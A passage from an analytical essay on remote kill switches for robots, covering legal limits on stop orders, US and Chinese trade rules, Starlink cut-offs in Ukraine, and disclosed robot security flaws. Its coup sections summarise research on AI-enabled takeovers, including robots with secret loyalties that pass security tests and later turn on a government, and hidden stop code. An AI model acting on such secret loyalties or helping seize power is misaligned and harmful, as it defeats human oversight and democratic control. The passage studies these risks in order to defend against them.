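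The rules had gaps. An official can follow one 15-day order with another, and the review committees consist of officials judging their colleagues' decisions. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that the central government kept no records of the shutdowns, so nobody could judge whether they worked. A law on stop orders could close these gaps by capping the total length of a stop, having a judge do the review and publishing a count of all orders. Without the rules, there might have been many more than 84 shutdowns (there were 116 the year before), but the result isn't encouraging, given that India is a democracy with a functioning supreme court.

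Owners can appeal a stop order only if they know about it. An owner whose robot won't start may think it is broken and spend a week with a repair service, as Harishankar did with his vacuum cleaner, before suspecting an official order. Owners should therefore be told which authority issued the order, why, and where to appeal. Investigators will sometimes want to delay this explanation, for example to avoid warning a stalker they are about to arrest, but they can hardly hide that the robot has stopped.

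An appeal is of little use unless it is decided quickly. Togo cut off the internet during protests in September 2017. In June 2020, the court of the West African regional bloc ECOWAS ruled that the shutdown was unlawful and awarded the applicants compensation. By then the protests were long over, and the shutdown had already served the government's purpose.

Compensation is the safeguard most likely to be missing by default. In 2015, police in Colorado wrecked a family's house while trying to get an armed shoplifter out of it. A federal appeals court held in *Lech v. Jackson* (2019) that the constitution didn't require the city to pay for the damage, because the police had been enforcing the criminal law. Owners of wrongly stopped robots could expect the same result, so a legislature that wants them compensated will have to write that into the statute.

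Having to compensate owners would also make officials more careful. In an invented example, a ministry stops 5,000 robots for three days, and each robot earns its owner $80 a day, so the owners lose $1.2 million. If the ministry pays them from its own budget, its officials will ask beforehand whether the order is necessary. The effect is weaker if the national treasury pays, and $1.2 million won't deter a government fighting for survival in either case.

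The main weakness of all these safeguards is that they depend on courts that can rule against the government and on officials who then obey. The countries where people have most to fear from a switch mostly lack such courts. Myanmar's 85 internet shutdowns, for example, came under military rule. EFF's objection to relying on legal limits, raised against California's phone law, applies more strongly here. Where courts are reliable, a state power to stop individual robots under warrant can be reasonable. A power to stop every robot in a district is much harder to justify even there, because its legitimate uses are rare and a later government will inherit it.

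### The American ban on new foreign robots

A foreign government with influence over a robot's manufacturer could also order robots stopped. The United States acted on this concern on 28 July 2026, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added "foreign-produced advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that it considers an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need FCC authorisation before anyone can sell them in the United States. Equipment on the list can't get a new authorisation, so new models can't enter the market.

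The commission had no discretion, because national security agencies had made the decision the day before. In a determination quoted by the FCC (2026), the agencies warned that hostile actors could use data from the robots to spy on Americans, help foreign intelligence services or "remotely commandeer the robots". They also cited security flaws that outsiders might exploit.

Commandeering a robot is worse than stopping it, since someone who can control a humanoid can make it attack its owner. The same notice lists foreign-produced power inverters, which convert the current from solar panels and batteries for use on the grid. The agencies describe a kill switch more directly there, because they fear that foreign firms could "turn off the inverters".

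There is some precedent for disabling equipment from abroad. Reuters reported in May 2025 that someone in China had disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, though it couldn't establish how many. The incident led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Sol-Ark and Deye. It looks more like a quarrel over sales than an attack by a state, but a state could have used the same connection to attack.

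The definition of a covered robot is broad. According to the law firm Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*, it covers machines that move on the ground at a distance from a human operator, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) including any dock, and have a sensor, controlling software and a connection of at least 200 kilobits per second. This includes humanoids, robot dogs, warehouse vehicles, delivery robots and the heavier household robots, but not drones, cars, certain medical devices or fixed industrial arms.

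"Foreign-produced" means anything that fails the test for American goods in federal purchasing. A robot passes if it is manufactured in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65% of the cost of its components, a threshold that rises to 75% in 2029. Parts from allied countries don't count as domestic, and a robot from Germany or South Korea is treated the same as one from China.

A foreign maker can apply to the Department of War for an exemption until 1 January 2028. The application must include plans for hiring and investment in the United States, including the square footage of new factory space. Square footage has no bearing on whether someone can commandeer a robot, so the government evidently wants a domestic robot industry as well as safer robots. It is hard to tell from the rules which aim mattered more.

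Under the decision, shops may still import and sell any model that the commission had authorised earlier, and customers may keep using the robots they have bought, according to an FCC (2026) fact sheet. The decision doesn't affect purchases by the federal government either, a gap that the Cotton and Schumer bill would close. If a foreign power could commandeer an existing model in July, it still can, and the number of those robots may keep growing.

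Manufacturers could use software updates to commandeer robots, but without updates nobody would repair the flaws that let others do so. Under rules in force since December 2025, a manufacturer may not modify equipment on the Covered List, even if the commission authorised it before the listing. Sidley points out that this would have prohibited even the smallest security patch. The commission therefore waived the prohibition on the same day, until at least 1 January 2029, for software updates that reduce harm to American consumers.

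Ending the waiver in 2029 would not solve this, because the prohibition makes updates unlawful but doesn't close the connection. A law-abiding manufacturer would stop sending patches, while one acting for a hostile government could still send anything it liked to its robots, which by then would have many known flaws.

China is restricting the same trade from the export side. From 29 December 2026 its exporters will need licences for certain legged robots and for specified joints, software and technologies, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*. The commerce ministry cites military uses such as reconnaissance. If China refused licences for spare joints during a dispute, foreign customers would lose their robots one by one as parts failed. This is a weaker threat than a fleet-wide stop because customers would have months to find substitutes, but a government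 can carry it out openly and call it trade policy.

### What Oslo found in its buses

People often claim that a foreign manufacturer could disable a machine, but the claim is rarely tested. Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding county, tested it in 2025 by taking two electric buses inside a mountain, where the rock shielded them from outside signals, and examining what each could send and receive. One was a new bus from Yutong, a Chinese manufacturer, and the other was a three-year-old bus from VDL, a Dutch manufacturer.

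Ruter reported that Yutong had direct digital access to the bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the system that controls the battery and power supply. The company could reach that system over the mobile network through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that Yutong could in theory use this access to stop the bus or make it inoperable. Yutong could not drive the bus remotely, and the bus's cameras were not connected to the internet. The Dutch bus could not receive software updates over the air.

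Ruter didn't find that Yutong had ever misused its access or had installed anything for that purpose. Yutong said that it followed local laws and used the data for maintenance. Ruter found an ordinary update channel that also let Yutong stop the buses, as such a channel would on nearly any connected machine. The Dutch bus was older as well as from a different country, so the comparison doesn't show that the manufacturer's nationality made the difference. A newer European bus with over-the-air updates would give its manufacturer much the same power.

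It matters which government can pressure the manufacturer. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires companies to support and cooperate with state intelligence work, and a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse an order in a crisis. A Dutch company could at least challenge such an order in court, and Norway has much less reason to expect one from the Netherlands.

Ruter's remedies were modest. The bus had few links between its systems, so the operator could cut it off from the network by removing the SIM card, though this would also disable other connected functions. Ruter also planned stricter requirements for future purchases and a way to delay incoming signals so that it could inspect updates before they reached the bus.

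### Does domestic production remove the switch?

Building robots domestically doesn't remove the switch, because domestic manufacturers also need a channel for sending updates. Under the American rules, it may not even change who holds the switch. Sidley notes that the test depends on where the robot was made and what its parts cost, not on where it was designed or its software was written. A robot assembled in Ohio from mostly American parts would pass even if engineers in Shenzhen maintained its software, while one with Californian software and a Korean body would fail.

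The Commerce Department's rule for connected cars addresses the danger more directly if the fear is that somebody abroad will send a command. It concerns links to China or Russia, and its software restrictions begin with model year 2027. For that danger, who writes the software and holds the keys matters more than who made the hardware. The hardware test does address a different worry, that a supplier could cut off parts.

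Where domestic production moves the keys to a domestic company, it replaces the risk that a foreign government will stop the robots with the risk that the domestic government will. A foreign government would most likely use its switch in a war or a severe crisis, against the whole fleet at once. It could probably do so only once, because every other customer would then look for a new supplier. The domestic government has much more interest than a foreign one in, for example, a particular trade union in Ohio, and it could use its power often and on a small scale without frightening anyone who isn't a target.

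A switch controlled by a foreign company is unreliable protection for a citizen who fears her own government, because foreign companies also want to keep selling in her country. In October 2019, after criticism in Chinese state media, Apple removed an app that protesters in Hong Kong were using to track the police. In September 2021, Apple and Google removed a voting app made by allies of the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny after officials threatened to prosecute the companies' local staff. A robot maker with an office and thousands of customers in a country would face the same pressure.

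Few smaller countries could support a robot industry of their own, so most can only choose who holds the switch for the robots they import. Buying from an ally reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. In March 2025 several European governments faced questions about whether the United States could disable the American F-35 fighters they had bought. The Pentagon's F-35 office denied that the aircraft has a kill switch, but the aircraft depends on American software and spare parts, so the buyers would have trouble flying it for long if the United States objected.

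For most countries, then, a robot's origin matters less than whether its owner can refuse an update and keep the robot working. Ruter can try to arrange this because it buys hundreds of buses and can pay engineers to inspect Yutong's updates. A family with one humanoid robot can't, so it would need an independent body to inspect updates for it.

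## Could control of the switch help someone seize power, or help to stop them?

A government that stops a trade union's robots is using power it already holds, but a kill switch could also help someone take power unlawfully or keep it after losing an election. This concern starts from the fact that rulers have always depended on people who could refuse to work for them.

### The argument from refusal

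A ruler needs soldiers and police to enforce orders, and train drivers, nurses and clerks to keep the country running. In March 1920 a rebel brigade occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. The elected government fled, millions of workers went on strike, civil servants ignored Kapp's instructions, and he gave up within five days. During the August 1991 coup attempt in Moscow, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed in three days.

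*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how AI could erode people's influence over their own institutions, describes two ways security forces restrain the government they serve. They can refuse particular orders, and they can overthrow the government or stand aside while somebody else does. The second threat limits how much the government can harm the part of the population its forces come from. Automation weakens both restraints, because robots have no relatives among the people they are ordered to act against.

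Refusal doesn't always help the lawful side. In 1920 German army commanders also refused to fire on the rebels, which is how Kapp got into Berlin. But refusal usually works only if many people make the same choice, so a plotter with little support has trouble getting far.

If robots take over the work of soldiers, drivers and carers, the power to halt the country by stopping that work passes from those workers to whoever holds the kill switch. A general strike needs millions of people to agree and to go without pay, whereas a single holder can order a fleet-wide stop in an afternoon. That holder could disable the robots of a rival party or a loyal army unit while leaving his own running, or threaten to halt the trams and the care homes unless parliament gives way.

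A kill switch can only disable robots, so a plotter who holds one still needs people or working robots to occupy a parliament or arrest a judge. He could use the army's robots if he also controlled the update channel and could reprogram them to obey him.

Disabling part of the opposition may still be enough to seize power. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that a coup is largely a coordination problem, in which most officers want to end up on the winning side and so try to guess what the others will do. This is why plotters traditionally seize the radio station and announce that they have already won. Shutting down all of an army's robots at once would also do much to persuade officers that the plotters had won.

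### Coups with few conspirators

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that an army of robot soldiers might tempt leaders to take over the government, and that we shouldn't ignore this risk just because today's leaders mean well. The fullest account of the risk is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute, also explains the argument in a long interview on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), starting with how people stage coups without AI.

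The paper describes three ways advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. A head of state or general could replace human staff with AI systems loyal to him personally, so that he no longer needs supporters. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems. For example, its military robots could pass every security test, then turn on the government once the army has deployed them. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade, hack and design weapons better than any opponents could.

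*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives a hypothetical example of this last route, in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next system before anyone outside can check how they use it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that a dictator could put down every uprising with a loyal automated police force, which would make the dictatorship far harder to end than one staffed by humans.

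A hidden kill switch is a simpler form of secret loyalty. Making a robot stand still on cue takes only a few lines of code, whereas making it attack its own government takes software that can recognise the moment, choose targets and keep fighting. Testers are also less likely to find the few lines, as happened with the Polish railway's trains. A plotter with the switch would still need a force of his own, but he could stop the government's robots without being able to command them.

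Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to adopt and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, let auditors look for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading companies, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. Using several suppliers would also limit the power of any one kill switch, since a plotter would need a switch from each supplier. The rules against misuse could restore something like soldiers' refusal to obey unlawful orders, if military robots reliably declined such orders. But training robots to do this would not protect against a stop order, because a robot can't decline anything once it has stopped.

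Some critics consider AI systems that seize power for themselves the greater danger. They point out that a successful coup by a human would at least show that the AI did as it was told. The reply is that an attempted coup makes an AI takeover a greater danger, because the plotters would have to trust AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily bring in people to supervise it. Sharing the best systems more widely also has a drawback, since it gives more people the chance to misuse them.

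The argument is also limited by how much of an army consists of robots. Armies use large numbers of drones, but people still launch, repair and supply them, so a coup without human soldiers is some way off. If legislators wait until such a coup is possible, however, the robots may already be in service and someone may already hold the keys.

### Musk's "robot army"

On Tesla's earnings call of 22 October 2025, its chief executive, Elon Musk, raised the question of control over the company's robots. He asked investors to approve a pay plan that could raise his stake in Tesla from 13% to about a quarter, with the delivery of a million Optimus humanoids as one of its targets. The Autopian quotes him as asking whether, if he built "this enormous robot army", somebody could then oust him. He said he wanted "not control, but a strong influence" over it.

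Later in the call, he said he needed a voting share in the "mid-twenties", enough for influence "but not so much that I can't be fired if I go insane", according to Webull's *Tesla (TSLA) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). He was complaining about firms that advise shareholders how to vote, whose recommendations many index funds follow. Shareholders approved the plan that November.

Musk was describing a real form of influence, although he probably used the phrase "robot army" for effect, since the plan was about factory and household robots and he didn't mention a kill switch. A company's shareholders choose its board, the board appoints its chief executive, and the chief executive's staff keep the keys and run the update channel. Anyone with influence over Tesla would therefore have influence over any Optimus that accepts Tesla's updates, including robots that customers have bought.

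A shareholder with 25% of the shares has more than a quarter of the votes cast when some other shareholders don't vote. If the owners of three quarters of all shares vote, including him, he casts a third of the votes, and his opponents need more than three quarters of the rest to outvote him. Musk could still lose such a vote, and he has said he should be able to. But people who live alongside the robots have no vote unless they own shares.

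### Starlink in Ukraine

Musk's satellite company, SpaceX, already has a similar power over Ukraine's army, which uses the company's Starlink ground terminals in the war to communicate, aim artillery and fly drones. The terminals aren't robots, but SpaceX can disable them remotely even if the soldiers using them object.

Reuters (2025) reported that in late September 2022 Musk ordered SpaceX engineers to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, which Ukraine was trying to retake. Three people familiar with the order said that staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connection, and artillery units struggled to hit their targets. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said that an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav failed as a result. Ukraine later took both Beryslav and Kherson, so the order only delayed the advance.

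SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but didn't specify any error, and Musk had written earlier in 2025 that "we would never do such a thing". The evidence for the order itself is fairly strong, because three people described it independently of the soldiers who lost their connections. The evidence for the military effect and the length of the outage is weaker. One witness said the outage lasted several hours, and another said several days. This episode is separate from the better-known one in Crimea, where Musk says he only refused to extend coverage to an area that had never had it.

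The three people thought Musk feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke Russia into using nuclear weapons, a fear some senior American officials shared. He may have been sincere, and conceivably right. But he made a decision about somebody else's war without having to explain it to any court, parliament or voter. Ukrainian troops didn't know about the decision and suspected a fault or sabotage. Such confusion would help a plotter, because a commander who thought his robots had broken down would call a technician instead of summoning help.

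In early 2026 SpaceX used the same power against Russia. Russian forces had obtained terminals despite American sanctions and were mounting them on attack drones. Bereziuk writes in *Ministry of Defense* that drones controlled over the internet struck a passenger train in the Kharkiv region on 27 January, and that Ukraine then asked SpaceX for help. The company imposed emergency limits within two days. From 2 February Ukrainians had to register their terminals for a "whitelist", and SpaceX blocked those that weren't on it.

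*Ukrainian Defense Ministry says Starlink terminals used by Russia in Ukraine* (Kent, Vlasova et al., 2026) quotes an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister who said that Russian command had collapsed and assaults had stopped in many areas. He had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Some Russian military bloggers wrote that the army had no alternative to Starlink, while others wrote that its radios still worked. The block also cut off some Ukrainians who hadn't yet registered. One officer said it left two of her combat positions without communication until her unit brought in another system.

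This is about the best case for a remote kill switch. Without firing a shot, Ukraine quickly disabled equipment that an invading army had no right to use. But it could do so only because SpaceX agreed, and eight months later Ukraine was again the target.

### Who gave the order in October 2026?

On 13 October 2026, Ukraine's fast-moving drones began losing their connection to Starshield, the military version of Starlink. Soon the drones' terminals worked only at speeds up to about 160 km/h, too slow for some of the interceptors that chase Russian attack drones. The limits came as President Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries, and lasted until 24 October.

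Two American officials and a Western one said the order came from inside the White House, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. They didn't say who had given it, and a senior American official denied that the president had. Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits were up to the military or the president. The secretaries of defence and state each suggested that SpaceX could decide for itself, according to a letter from two senators published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026). Trump told reporters, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" (IBTimes UK, *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown*, 2026). Press reports also said Musk had proposed the limits to Trump.

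In November Ukraine's president reported new disruptions. SpaceX replied that "there has been no change", according to The Kyiv Independent's *US Democrats direct Musk to preserve records on Ukraine's Starlink restriction* (2026).

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members from Silicon Valley wrote that either a private contractor had made life-and-death decisions about national security alone, or the president had cut off critical military communications supporting an ally. Both possibilities rightly alarmed them. Uncertainty about who is responsible for using a kill switch is itself dangerous, because when a government and a company can each plausibly blame the other, neither suffers much politically for using it.

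Congress did respond. Senators told Musk to preserve his records and gave SpaceX until 30 November to confirm it was doing so. Jim Himes, who expects to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January, warned that it could not fund systems "the government will not fully control". This pressure may well prevent a repeat. But the limits lasted 11 days, and a coup can be over in one night, so investigations and budgets are too slow to be the only protection.

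### A switch that could stop a coup

The opposite argument is that a legislature or court should have its own switch. On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Members climbed fences to get in, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 of them voted to end it. The troops withdrew, and some officers later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag members out.

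The vote worked because soldiers and officers respected it. If Yoon had sent robots that obeyed only him, the vote would not have stopped them. It could have stopped robots only if they accepted the assembly's stop order over the president's objections. Robots would remove the soldiers' power to refuse orders, and a switch of this kind would replace it with a power that a constitution can assign to somebody.

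A plotter would try to prevent the vote or jam the order. An operating lease that the legislature has to renew is harder to defeat, because arresting the members doesn't produce a renewal. Similarly, after 1689 England's law on army discipline lapsed unless Parliament renewed it, usually every year, and the US constitution still limits army funding to two years at a time. A robot army could have a much shorter lease. But even a 14-day lease would have outlasted both Kapp's putsch and the Moscow coup, so it would do more to stop a usurper from staying in power than from taking it. It would also give his engineers up to two weeks to replace the keys.

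A switch may also be needed against private owners. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* raises the possibility that somebody outside the state could build an automated army from scratch. If no robot has a switch, whoever owns the most robots has the advantage. An owner of 100,000 humanoids could send them all to one place, while 100,000 families with one each would first have to agree on what to do, and most would keep their robot at home. Having no switch therefore protects ordinary people fairly well when they own most of the robots, but if a billionaire or a manufacturer owns most of them, it protects that owner instead. If that owner is the manufacturer, a switch held by the manufacturer is useless.

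### How many robots the switch reaches

The relative strength of these arguments depends partly on market share. Suppose a plotter has 4,000 working robots that nobody else can stop, and forces loyal to the government have 10,000 of equal quality. To outnumber the loyal robots, he would have to disable more than 60% of them. If the loyal forces had bought each make in the same proportion as humanoid buyers worldwide did in early 2026, a switch for the largest make would disable 43% of their robots and leave 5,700, still more than he has. Switches for the two largest makes would disable 74% and leave 2,600.

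Buying from many suppliers therefore protects a government, provided that their robots don't share a software supplier or a network whose owner could stop them all. The 60% figure is probably too reassuring, though, because if Singh is right, the sudden loss of 43% could convince the remaining commanders that the plotter had won. A legislature's switch likewise has to reach most of the usurper's robots to be of much use.

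A threat to switch off the robots that civilians use is stronger the more a country relies on them and the less it has to replace them with. Halting every delivery robot in 2026 would be a nuisance, but if robots fed patients and ran the ports, halting them could force a government to give way in days, before it could buy or build replacements. Only substitutes that already exist would help, such as a second make of robot, staff who still know the job, or vehicles that people can drive. Poland pays for several satellite systems alongside Starlink for this reason, and its foreign minister told Reuters that in wartime "you want duplicated systems". In peacetime, competition tends to eliminate such reserves because they cost money, as spare nurses do for a hospital.

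The threat is also weaker if the holder can't choose whose robots to stop, because his own supporters suffer too, as they do in an internet shutdown. A switch that can only stop every robot at once is mostly useful as a risky last resort.

### Whether soldiers' and police robots are exempt

Armies will want their robots exempted from any general kill switch, with good reason. If a legislature can stop a robot, an enemy who steals the key might be able to stop it too. A robot that needs a regularly renewed lease to keep running will stop if the enemy jams the renewals, which was the weakness in Zittrain's proposal for tanks. Exemptions are also the usual practice. European machinery law excludes machines designed specially for military or police use, and the EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

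But exempting some robots can reverse a kill switch's effect on political power. If every civilian robot has a switch and no police robot does, a government that turns against its citizens can disable their robots and keep using its own. A rule meant to stop burglars would then make a coup by people in office easier, even if it made a coup by a private robot owner harder.

A legislature could treat police and military robots differently. The case for putting police robots under an outside switch is strong, because they are the ones a ruler would send against a crowd. The objection that an enemy could disable them hardly applies, since they work at home and don't normally face foreign jammers. For an army, the risk of being disarmed in a war may well outweigh the risk of a coup, at least in a country with a hostile neighbour. Such a country could instead keep enough human soldiers, in units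 that don't depend on the robots, that their refusal to take part in a coup could still hinder it.

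## What happens if an outsider takes over the switch?

Armies fear that an enemy could steal the key to their robots, and everyone else's robots face the same risk. A robot obeys any stop order with a valid signature, whether the manufacturer or a thief signed it, and a thief doesn't care about the contracts, laws and reputation that restrain a manufacturer. The thief could stop a city's delivery robots and demand a ransom, or sell the key to a hostile government. An engineer who already works with the key could do the same without breaking in.

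A central switch also makes an attack more profitable. Suppose breaking into a robot costs $20,000 in skilled work, and its owner would pay $500 to get it working again. The attack loses money if every robot has its own key. But if one key controls 10,000 robots, their owners might pay up to $5 million in total, so a criminal could spend far more than $20,000 to steal it and still profit. To keep the risk from growing, the manufacturer therefore has to guard the key better as it sells more robots.

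### One failure or many

Suppose a care home has ten robots, and each has a 1% chance of being out of action on any given day because of its own fault, such as a worn joint. Three or more will be out on the same day only about once in 24 years, and all ten practically never. Now suppose the robots never break down but all depend on one server, which has a 1% chance of failing on any given day. The average loss is still a tenth of a robot per day, but all ten robots stop together three or four times a year.

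If one of the ten robots stops, the staff and the other nine can share its work, but if all ten stop, nobody may be able to lift the patients out of bed. When one cause disables many machines at once, it is called a common failure. A server outage stops only the robots whose operating leases run out during it. An attacker who controls the server and its key can also stop robots that run until they receive a stop order, and can do so when it would cause the most harm.

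A mistake can spread as far as an attack. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million Windows machines had crashed, fewer than 1% of the world's total. Airlines and hospitals relied on many of these machines, so thousands of flights were cancelled and operations were postponed. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft.

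Withdrawing the update didn't fix the crashed computers, because most couldn't stay running long enough to download the correction. Technicians had to repair many by hand, which took days. A faulty update could leave robots in the same state. A mistaken stop order should be easier to reverse, provided the robot keeps its radio on and can receive an order to restart. But an employee who means to stop one robot could stop the whole fleet by choosing the wrong entry in a menu.

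### Robots that outsiders have reached

In early 2026 a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, and found that the servers accepted him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to Lichtenberg's *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (2026). He could have watched live video, listened through the microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes, but he reported the flaw instead.

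DJI says it had already identified the problem itself in late January, and that its investigation found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes* (2026) reports that the company has fixed the flaw and promised Azdoufal $30,000. However, TechSpot reports that the first fix had not reached every device and that Azdoufal later found further weaknesses.

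Another researcher found a similar flaw in Shark's robot vacuums, in which a credential from one vacuum also worked on others in the same region of the company's cloud service. James (2026) reported in *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* that the flaw exposed live video, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords. The researcher saw more than 1.5 million Shark devices in one region within 24 hours, and about 674,000 of them responded in a way suggesting they could receive commands. He took control only of a vacuum he had bought, so nobody knows how many of the others were vulnerable. He had told the manufacturer in March, according to Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk*. The company fixed the flaw on its servers on 20 July, three days after James's article.

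The closest precedent for a stolen kill switch involves Unitree, one of the two largest makers of humanoids. In March 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that the company's Go1 robot dog came with an undocumented remote access service called CloudSail. Anyone with the right key could control every connected dog and see through its cameras. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Could Unleash Chaos Through Backdoor in China-Made Robot Dogs* reports that 1,919 devices had connected to the service, though only two were still active.

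Unitree said that hackers had illegally obtained the management key, and that it had shut down the service and its newer robots were unaffected. Makris told Axios that he couldn't say whether the company had meant to build a surveillance tool or had just been sloppy (*Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product*, 2025). Either way, one key gave the manufacturer remote access to its robots, and outsiders obtained it. Unitree cancelled the key within two days of the report. But the robots would become vulnerable again if the company issued another key, according to AHA!'s formal disclosure, *CVE-2025-2894* (2025).

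In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre disclosed a flaw in four of Unitree's newer robots, two robot dogs and two humanoids, that gave an attacker within radio range complete control. They warned that one infected robot could infect others nearby, so an attack could spread without a central server. They had contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped replying in July. After the disclosure, Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*.

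In August 2026 another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed more flaws in one version of Unitree's G1 humanoid. SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* reported that Unitree had already closed a related gap in its cloud service but that nobody had confirmed a fix for the robot itself. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released new software on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, and Laflamme praised the company's quick response.

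The same article describes flaws in a robot dog that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces. An outsider on the robot's own wireless network could steer it or trigger its emergency stop, and another flaw let an attacker shut out the real operator. Spain's cybersecurity agency knew of no fix.

Robot flaws are often fixed slowly, as they were in these cases. A database that security researchers launched in December 2026 has confirmed evidence of a fix for only 127 of 255 flaws specific to robots, compared with 90% of flaws in AI software. The true share for robots is probably higher, because manufacturers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it, as Unitree did with the Go1. Researchers found the flaws described here, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used them to disable a fleet, perhaps because few people yet depend on a robot enough to pay a ransom for it.

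### The off switch in the electricity meter

In 2010 power companies in Europe and America were beginning to install hundreds of millions of "smart" electricity meters with a remote off switch. Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria argued in *Who controls the off switch?* that these meters would give an enemy a new way to attack a country. Britain alone planned to install 47 million, according to a 2010 Light Blue Touchpaper blog post of the same title, which announced the paper.

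The energy companies wanted the switch mainly for customers who didn't pay. Moving such a customer to a prepayment meter could take a court order and a home visit, which sometimes put staff at risk. With a smart meter, the company only had to send a message. Starter-interrupt devices offer car lenders the same saving.

Before homes had electricity meters with remote off switches, an enemy who wanted to black out a country had to attack power stations, transmission lines or substations, which their operators were defending better and better. An attacker who took over the meters' control centre could disconnect millions of homes and lock the power company out so that it couldn't reconnect them. Electricians would have to bypass the meters one at a time. Some people would die of cold or because medical equipment failed, and replacing the meters would take years. Anderson and Fuloria thought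 the attacker might be a hostile state, a terrorist group, militant environmentalists, a blackmailer or a former employee.

A button in each home would let customers turn the power back on, but those who hadn't paid could press it too, just as a burglar could press a restart button on his robot.

Anderson and Fuloria suggested several partial remedies. A meter could warn the household and wait 14 days before switching to prepayment, which would expose an attack before it took effect. If one company lost its key, another company and the regulator could jointly take over its meters, but only a few thousand a day, so that an attacker couldn't seize them all the same way. A backup key in a vault could override a stolen one. They admitted that this only moves the problem, because somebody might steal the regulator's key or get a job at the company. For robots, a 14-day wait would suit a shutdown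 over an unpaid loan, but it would be too long to stop a burglary.

Britain eventually added a limit to its national meter network. If a power company sends more commands than a set threshold, the network holds them for checking, so a thief with one company's key would have trouble disconnecting all its customers at once.

### Can access be kept for the authorities alone?

In 2015 the FBI director and the British prime minister were calling for guaranteed police access to encrypted messages and phones. Fifteen security specialists answered in *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2015) that nobody could build such access safely. They compared the idea to making every airliner controllable from the ground, which might help in a hijacking but is so complex and dangerous that nobody takes the proposal seriously.

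Their central argument is that if the police have a key that opens everything, anyone who steals it can open everything too. Security engineers normally protect such a valuable key by keeping it offline or dividing it among several people, but both precautions are impractical when the police want quick access. Thousands of police agencies would need a way to make requests, and an intruder could impersonate any of them. Other governments would demand the same access, and somebody would have to decide which ones deserved it.

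They also argued that extra access makes software more complicated, and complicated software has more flaws. Companies would find these flaws harder to detect because the police would use the access in secret. Finally, many services now delete each temporary key after use so that a thief who steals one can't read old messages, and guaranteed access would mean giving up this protection.

Phone networks show how access built for the authorities can be misused. For ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used a wiretapping feature meant for the authorities to listen to about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister. At Telecom Italia, insiders appear to have enabled the wiretapping of 6,000 people between 1996 and 2006. When the US National Security Agency tested telephone switches with government-mandated access, it found security problems in every one. In 2024, American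 officials confirmed that Chinese state hackers had copied data that phone companies had collected under court orders.

The argument about speed applies fully to robots, since a switch meant to stop burglaries has to work within minutes at any hour. The argument about other governments also applies fully. If 20 countries each have a key that can stop every robot of one make, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing its key, the chance that at least one country loses its key is about 18% a year.

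Other parts apply less well. Someone who steals a stop key can't use it to read old messages, and a stop command is simpler to build than a system for accessing every messaging service. The Greek wiretaps went unnoticed for ten months, but owners notice within hours that their robots have stopped, even if they don't know why. Quick discovery limits how long an attacker can use the key, but it doesn't help a patient who fell when the robot stopped.

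Akalin and Giaretta (2026) argue in *From Chat Control to Robot Control* that outsiders could also exploit monitoring built into robots, because keys leak and access controls fail. They examine a European Union proposal against child sexual abuse, nicknamed Chat Control, which would encourage communication services to scan what their users send. They argue that its definitions are broad enough to cover a robot through which a sick child attends school or an elderly patient talks to a nurse, so manufacturers might build in monitoring. A breach could be more dangerous than one at a messaging service, because someone who breaks into a robot may be able to injure the person beside it as well as intercept their communications.

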